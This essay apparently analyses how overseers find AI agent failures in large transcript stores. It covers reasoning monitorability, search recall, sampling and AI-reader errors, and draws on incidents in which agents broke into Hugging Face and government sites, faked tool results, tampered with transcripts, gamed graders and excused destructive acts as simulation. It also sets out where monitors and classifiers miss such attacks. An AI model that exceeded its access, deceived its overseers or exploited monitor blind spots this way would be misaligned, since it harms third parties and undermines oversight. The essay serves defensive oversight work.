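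The measure has two drawbacks for planning telemetry. It compares reasoning with the prompt alone, although the usual alternative is a log that already contains the actions. It also uses accuracy, which reveals little about how well a monitor detects rare failures. If one run in 100 goes wrong, a monitor that approves every run is 99% accurate but catches no failures. A team should therefore report separately how many bad runs a monitor catches and how many good ones it flags.

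*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their input through the same layers several times. Monitors given only the final answer did much worse than monitors given the reasoning or everything. In several examples chosen as illustrations, all from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, more passes produced a shorter answer that no longer mentioned the cue in the prompt, while the reasoning still linked the cue to the answer. The tasks called for a single answer, whereas a long agent run contains commands and files that give a monitor more evidence even without the reasoning.

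OpenAI has released datasets and code from its December 2025 work on monitorability so that other developers can run comparable tests. It has also added results for o3, GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking to the models' system cards. Companies that repeat the tests on each new model could notice if reasoning becomes a less informative record. However, outsiders can't reproduce the whole set because some of the tests use private or restricted data.

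A model's visible reasoning can also leave out what an investigator needs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) collects examples from leading models in which the visible reasoning differs from the answer or action that follows. The paper attributes this to training that rewards reasoning for helping the model complete its task, so a detail that matters only to an overseer may disappear. Training that shortens the reasoning can remove more. The paper's training method restored much of the lost information in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, but a company buying access to a model has no control over how the provider trained it.

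None of the field-removal tests described above removes only the reasoning, so they can't show how much reasoning helps in finding a fault in a long run. Chen and colleagues argue that Who&When mainly lacks inputs, since its logs already include some reasoning. Their results support saving the inputs first. If the sub-agent's warning never reached the main agent, the main agent's reasoning could not mention it. Reasoning is more useful when the agent had the relevant facts and an overseer wants to know how it interpreted them, as in the replays of the Claude incidents.

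### Testing records on failures nobody foresaw

All of these studies begin with a failure that somebody has already identified or planted, and the choice of failure influences which record is most useful. Zhu and Pu planted wrong references, so the record of the chosen reference was decisive. Their seven groups of fields include none for permissions or approvals, but such fields might have mattered most if they had planted unauthorised actions.

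Planted faults can also leave accidental clues. Zhao and colleagues inserted faults into real runs and set five conditions the results had to meet to count as evidence. In the first version, inserting the faults left a mark that a simple rule found every time. The second version removed the mark but still didn't meet all five conditions, so they excluded both from their evidence. Elsewhere in their data, a rule based only on the order in which an agent's capabilities were listed found all 510 unnecessary ones without a false alarm. A field can therefore seem useful because of the test's design.

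Natural failures avoid that problem, but they enter a dataset only if somebody notices them. The datasets also cover only the records their makers thought to collect. For example, folder names on a package server were among the best evidence in the Hugging Face attack, but a study that removes fields from transcripts would never have ranked them.

Researchers could use existing data to approximate a test on unforeseen failures. Who&When Pro sorts its errors into 18 kinds. A team could choose the most useful fields using 17 of them, test that choice on the eighteenth, and repeat this until each kind has been left out once. A much lower score on the omitted kinds would mean that the chosen fields work mainly for the kinds of error used to choose them. Passing this test would be only a minimum requirement, because somebody had already thought of all 18 kinds.

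A stronger version would use three teams. The first chooses what to record within a fixed storage budget. The second, without seeing that choice, causes failures in a copy of the system while separate equipment captures everything, including full disk snapshots. The third investigates using only the first team's records, and may answer "cannot tell". The complete capture then shows whether each explanation was right. A wrong explanation should lose more points than "cannot tell", because it leads to the wrong repair.

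Unplanned failures would be an even better test. A company could fix its choice of fields on 1 January, keep much fuller records of some runs under restricted access, and investigate the following year's incidents twice, first with the chosen fields and then with everything. If investigators could explain 24 of 30 incidents from the chosen fields, the true share could plausibly be from 63% to 90%, so several companies would need to pool their results to compare two plans. They should also check a random sample of apparently successful runs against the systems those runs changed. Otherwise the test would leave out failures like the deletion of customers with unpaid invoices, which looked like a success for seven months.

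## How search, sampling and summaries narrow what overseers see

In most of the studies above, the reader starts with a run already known to have failed. At a large company, an overseer first has to find that run among thousands or millions of others. Software does most of the filtering, usually in several steps, and each step can drop the run or the one line in it that matters. The record stays in storage, so a later search could recover it, but people have little reason to repeat a search that seemed to work.

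### How recall multiplies

Suppose 1,000 stored transcripts contain a certain kind of failure. The company searches collections that hold 950 of them. A keyword filter passes on 90% of those, or 855, and an AI model that reads the filtered transcripts recognises 80% of what it receives, or 684. The overall recall is the product of the three rates:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684

Together, the steps lose almost a third of the failures, even though each rate seems respectable. Multiplying the rates gives an exact result only if each one is measured on the transcripts that got through the previous step. A company that measures each rate separately, on examples that are easier than real failures, will overestimate the share of failures that reach overseers.

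In this example, improving the AI reader from 80% to 90% would raise overall recall to 77%, while searching every collection would raise it only to 72%. The missing collections matter more than that comparison suggests, because a forgotten collection can contain every example of one kind of failure, and the overseer may never learn that this kind of failure exists.

Repeated failures are much easier to find than one-time failures. If a search has an independent 68% chance of finding each occurrence, it has a 32% chance of missing a failure that occurs in one run, but only about a 1% chance of completely missing one that occurs in four.

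| Step | What it favours | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing collections | Systems that people already consider risky | Old, unusual or mislabelled runs |
| Keyword search | Failures with distinctive words | Other wording, encoded commands |
| Classifier or AI reader | Failures that resemble its instructions | Harm that the agent explains away |
| Random sample | Common behaviour | Rare behaviour |
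| AI summary | The agent's own account of events | Deception, doubts, small details |
| Redaction for outsiders | Material the company is willing to disclose | Exact wording, victims' names, technical details |

### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic began looking for incidents on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and found three the next day. On July 30, it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and that the earliest incidents dated from April.

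Both statements depended on which transcripts Anthropic had searched. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff found another set of transcripts from tests with internet access that the July search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic explains that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides what to look for and where.

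A fast first search was the right choice because the affected organisations needed a warning. But a figure as exact as 141,006 can make a search look complete. It was the number of runs Anthropic had searched, and nobody had yet checked whether those were all the runs with internet access.

Anthropic then ran the wider search described earlier, which covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

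### How much a clean result supports

Finding all four known incidents is a useful but small test of the search. A search that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time. All four also took place in environments built by one company, Irregular, and earlier searches had found them, so they may be easier to recognise than undiscovered ones.

The result is good evidence that Anthropic's stored transcripts don't contain many more blatant break-ins over the internet. It is much weaker evidence about other failures, because the initial scan excluded any transcript without signs of internet access. The retailer's agent deleted customers from the company's own database, and its transcript might not contain any public internet addresses. In that case, a scan like Anthropic's would have left it among the roughly 472 million transcripts that Claude never reviewed.

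Anthropic could check those by reading a random sample. Suppose people read 3,000 of them and found nothing serious. If a share p of the unreviewed transcripts contained a serious case, the chance of this result would be:

(1 − p)^3000

The chance of drawing a clean sample falls to 5% when the true rate, p, is about 0.1%. A clean sample would therefore be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.1%, or some 470,000 transcripts. As a rule of thumb, a clean random sample of n records rules out rates above roughly 3/n.

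To bring that limit down to 1,000 transcripts, Anthropic would need a clean sample of about 1.4 million. People couldn't read that many, but it is only about 15% of what Claude had already reviewed. Claude's errors would weaken the result. If it recognised 80% of serious cases, the limit would rise to about 1,250.

A random sample can easily miss rare behaviour. In about 0.025% of training episodes for Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model took a reckless, dishonest or destructive action and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. A random sample of 3,000 episodes would contain no examples of this about 47% of the time. The behaviour was concentrated in certain tasks that involved operating websites and applications. Anthropic measured it by sampling within families of tasks and weighting the results by family size. This takes far less reading than a uniform sample, but someone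 has to suspect the right tasks first.

A sample of 3,000 transcripts is still worth reading because it could quickly reveal a failure that affects one transcript in 100. A filter can miss a common failure as easily as a rare one if the affected transcripts don't contain the words it matches.

### Two sets of transcripts from OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, began with transcripts that OpenAI had selected. On their first visit, they received about 80, then about 200 more after asking for them. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address, the vulnerabilities involved and the outside sandbox. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a single piece of text, the location of the agents' message board, and this set overlapped with the first.

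| | About 285 transcripts | 1,196 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Several signs of intrusion | One piece of text identifying the message board |
| Favours | Agents that took recognisable steps in the attack | Agents that read or wrote on the board |
| Can miss | Planning and research that led to the attack | Agents that worked alone or communicated elsewhere |
| Published | Partly; the investigators left out terms that named third parties | Yes, with the models, test and dates covered |

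Searching for signs of intrusion is a sensible way to learn how a break-in happened but a poor way to learn why. The attack grew out of earlier projects to fool the test's grader, and transcripts from those projects might not mention Hugging Face at all. After their second visit, Wijk and colleagues were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. With the 1,196 transcripts, they could follow projects from the first suggestion to the result, and they found that agents had faked the output of some tool calls.

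The message-board rule is also easier for outsiders to judge, because anyone who reads it can tell that it excludes an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 1,196 transcripts were a small part of the total.

The investigators had proposed a broader collection on August 3, but OpenAI kept the existing one because assembling the rest would have taken substantial extra time. It reversed that decision after tests that traced messages to their authors showed how much was missing.

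Those tests also depended on AI searches, which made errors. When OpenAI ran a second, more detailed search to find who wrote the 15 messages about the attack, it identified 6 authors, twice as many as the investigators' AI model had. The sample is tiny, but it shows that "not found" can mean the reader stopped looking too early.

The investigators worked with the 1.2 million entries on the package server that began with the agents' usual two letters. To check what this filter had left out, they examined a random sample of the other 18.8 million with help from an OpenAI researcher. The sample contained no obvious messages between agents, so the filter had worked well for finding messages. But the investigators estimate that more than 90% of the excluded entries were related to cheating on hacking tests, and that less than 5% came from ordinary use of the server. Someone looking for misconduct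 in general would have needed those entries.

### Errors in what the AI readers reported

The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

During the early visits, the investigators saved time by running many of their searches on 10 to 30 randomly chosen transcripts. Agents had faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts in the final collection. If the rate had been the same in the earlier collection, a random sample of 10 would have contained no examples about 48% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 11% of the time.

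The investigators later ran 12 searches across the whole collection, each for a different behaviour. For each part of a transcript, the model listed relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated examples and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. Three of the searches covered joint projects, team structures and attempts to evade security checks. The investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from these three, so it had little influence on the published account.

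They found that one agent had left a large amount of data out of a chart, which nobody noticed for some time, and that another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also found that the search for faked tool results had missed those of the agent that founded the message board.

The results also depended on how the search was defined. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser searches, which included some other ways of interfering with the grader, found around 50%. Both figures can be correct, but an overseer who receives only the percentage can't tell which definition was used.

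Overly charitable summaries are harder to catch than missing data. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reader to review the case, it said the summary might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Both readers had accepted the point of view of the agent they were meant to examine.

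GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. A company can reduce this risk by having another developer's model do part of the reading and comparing the answers.

The investigators believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they also say that without AI readers they couldn't have completed the investigation in the six days they had. Both points are convincing, so people should spend their limited reading time on the original passages behind the most important claims and on some passages that the AI considered harmless.

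### AI readers tested on known incidents

Anthropic tested several of its automated monitoring tools on three of the Claude incidents. These included a monitor that reviews transcripts after a run, the classifier behind auto mode (a Claude Code setting that checks each action before it happens), and the filters that block hacking requests in its released models. The percentages below are the shares of the agent's actions or turns that each tool flagged.

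| Reader | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, with the agent's reasoning | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Would have caught the incident |
| Monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% | No figure | Would probably have missed it |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Hacking filters | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |

The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It performed far better when it was given only the instructions, tool calls and results. In the internal research model's incident, by contrast, the monitor would have caught the harm only because the model identified it and wrote about it, since the harm was hard to recognise from the rest of the transcript.

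A company should therefore keep the reasoning and have the monitor read each high-risk run twice, once with the reasoning and once without it. This roughly doubles the cost, but neither reading alone would have been reliable on these three incidents.

The hacking filters would be useless for narrowing this kind of search, although they look effective. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, and a harmless run of the same test would trigger them too. With the internal research model, the auto-mode classifier was instead prone to missing the attack, because its instructions told it to allow the intended parts of such exercises and the attack looked much like one.

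A percentage of flagged actions also doesn't show whether a person would have seen the run. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions, so a rate of 1% would mean around 19 flags. A company that reviewed every run with at least one flag would have looked at this one, but the same rule might send reviewers far more harmless runs than they could read. Across 9.2 million transcripts, an AI reader that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would send people 9,200 false alarms.

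These tests cover only three incidents, all involving hacking. GPT-5's recall was 92% in the benchmark study by Kirgis and colleagues, but those tasks were short and the researchers knew what kinds of fault to look for. Recall may not be similar for a 30-hour run with an unknown problem.

### What outsiders receive

People outside the company see a narrower selection. The private report that Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI contained more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased others, marking places where they weren't sure what the agent had meant. OpenAI also removed details about how often containers reset and how the main model was trained. The investigators say that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

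That statement is valuable because readers couldn't check it themselves, but it doesn't let them test a different interpretation. The published accounts differ on whether the agents mainly wanted answers or information about the grader, and 30 passages from about 1,300 transcripts can't show how common each motive was.

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions but withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. Outsiders can therefore check its interpretation of the malicious package, but not of the Opus 4.7 runs, which it said in July had the most serious impact. METR has more access than the public under an agreement with Anthropic that runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it, so it can look for cases that Anthropic's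 own searches excluded.

An affected organisation may receive only a short notice, and even that can fail to reach the right people. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI discovered in August that its agents had broken into a government health data portal. The company reported this on September 10 in an email to a general government inbox.

### A review of 50 petabytes

OpenAI's wider review of its agents' activity shows how much an early count can change. *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) cites a person who estimated that the company had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. The number was still rising as OpenAI searched its logs, and the company expected the review to take months. On September 25, it said it had notified dozens of third parties. About a week later, it had notified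 more than 100 organisations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026).

The same article puts the data under review at about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) cites the Guardian for that cost and adds that OpenAI discovered only on September 29 that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June.

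Companies can fairly reply that nobody can read everything. If the 50 petabytes were all plain text, at about four bytes per token, they would contain 12.5 quadrillion tokens. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues, 400 million tokens a minute, reading them once would take about 60 years and, at an assumed $1 per million tokens, cost $12.5 billion. These figures are rough because much of the data may not be text, but OpenAI clearly has to choose what to read.

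OpenAI told ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*) that it sets priorities by the type and severity of the impact on third parties, and that it is also examining less serious activity. This order is right for the victims, who need to know quickly, but it is less suited to finding early warnings. When a team noticed the agents' message board in May, the board had harmed no third party, so a review in this order might have reached it late. Yet agents used a similar board to coordinate the attack in July.

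People may also disagree about the scope of a review. Reuters had earlier reported that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged those investigating the Hugging Face attack from including other incidents. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged deeper investigation. If investigators did leave other incidents out, for whatever reason, recall would suffer just as if they had forgotten to search a collection.

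Seetharaman and colleagues report that outside researchers, not OpenAI, uncovered many of the incidents. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) describes an investigation in which Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, linked OpenAI's agents to activity on 55 websites between March and September. Most of the data the agents collected was public.

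OpenAI could estimate the recall of its own review by publishing how many of the 55 cases on that list it had already found. If it had found 44, the estimated recall would be 80%, with a plausible range of 68% to 88%. The estimate would cover only activity that leaves traces on public websites. OpenAI might also have found some of the remaining cases later, since it was deliberately leaving less serious ones until the end.

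### Checking a selective review

An overseer who can't read everything can measure how much a search misses. One way is to hide known failures among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. To support a claim of at least 90% recall with 95% confidence, it would have to find 29 out of 29. The set should include honest mistakes, failures without distinctive words and cases in which the agent gives a persuasive excuse. Someone who didn't design the search should choose them. Real failures found by outsiders are better than deliberately created ones, which may contain accidental clues.

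Known cases can't represent failures that nobody has thought of, so the company also needs to audit random samples of what each step discarded: the collections nobody searched, the transcripts the filter rejected and the ones the AI reader labeled harmless. People need to read the original text in these audits, because a summary could repeat the error they are trying to find. If Anthropic found three serious cases in a random sample of 3,000 of its unreviewed transcripts, the best estimate for the whole group would be about 470,000 serious cases, and Anthropic would have to redesign the search.

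Companies should publish their search rules along with the results. Readers need to know the collections and dates covered, the search terms, the model that read the transcripts, its instructions and how many transcripts passed each step. Anthropic's figures of 481 million and 9.2 million are a good start. Some search terms would identify victims or help an agent avoid detection, and the company could show those only to an outside investigator.

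The investigator also needs access to the raw records, including the right to draw a random sample from everything the company has stored. The investigator can do this on the company's premises to protect private data, as happened at OpenAI. If a company will accept only one of these checks, it should be this one, because the investigator can use it to test the others.
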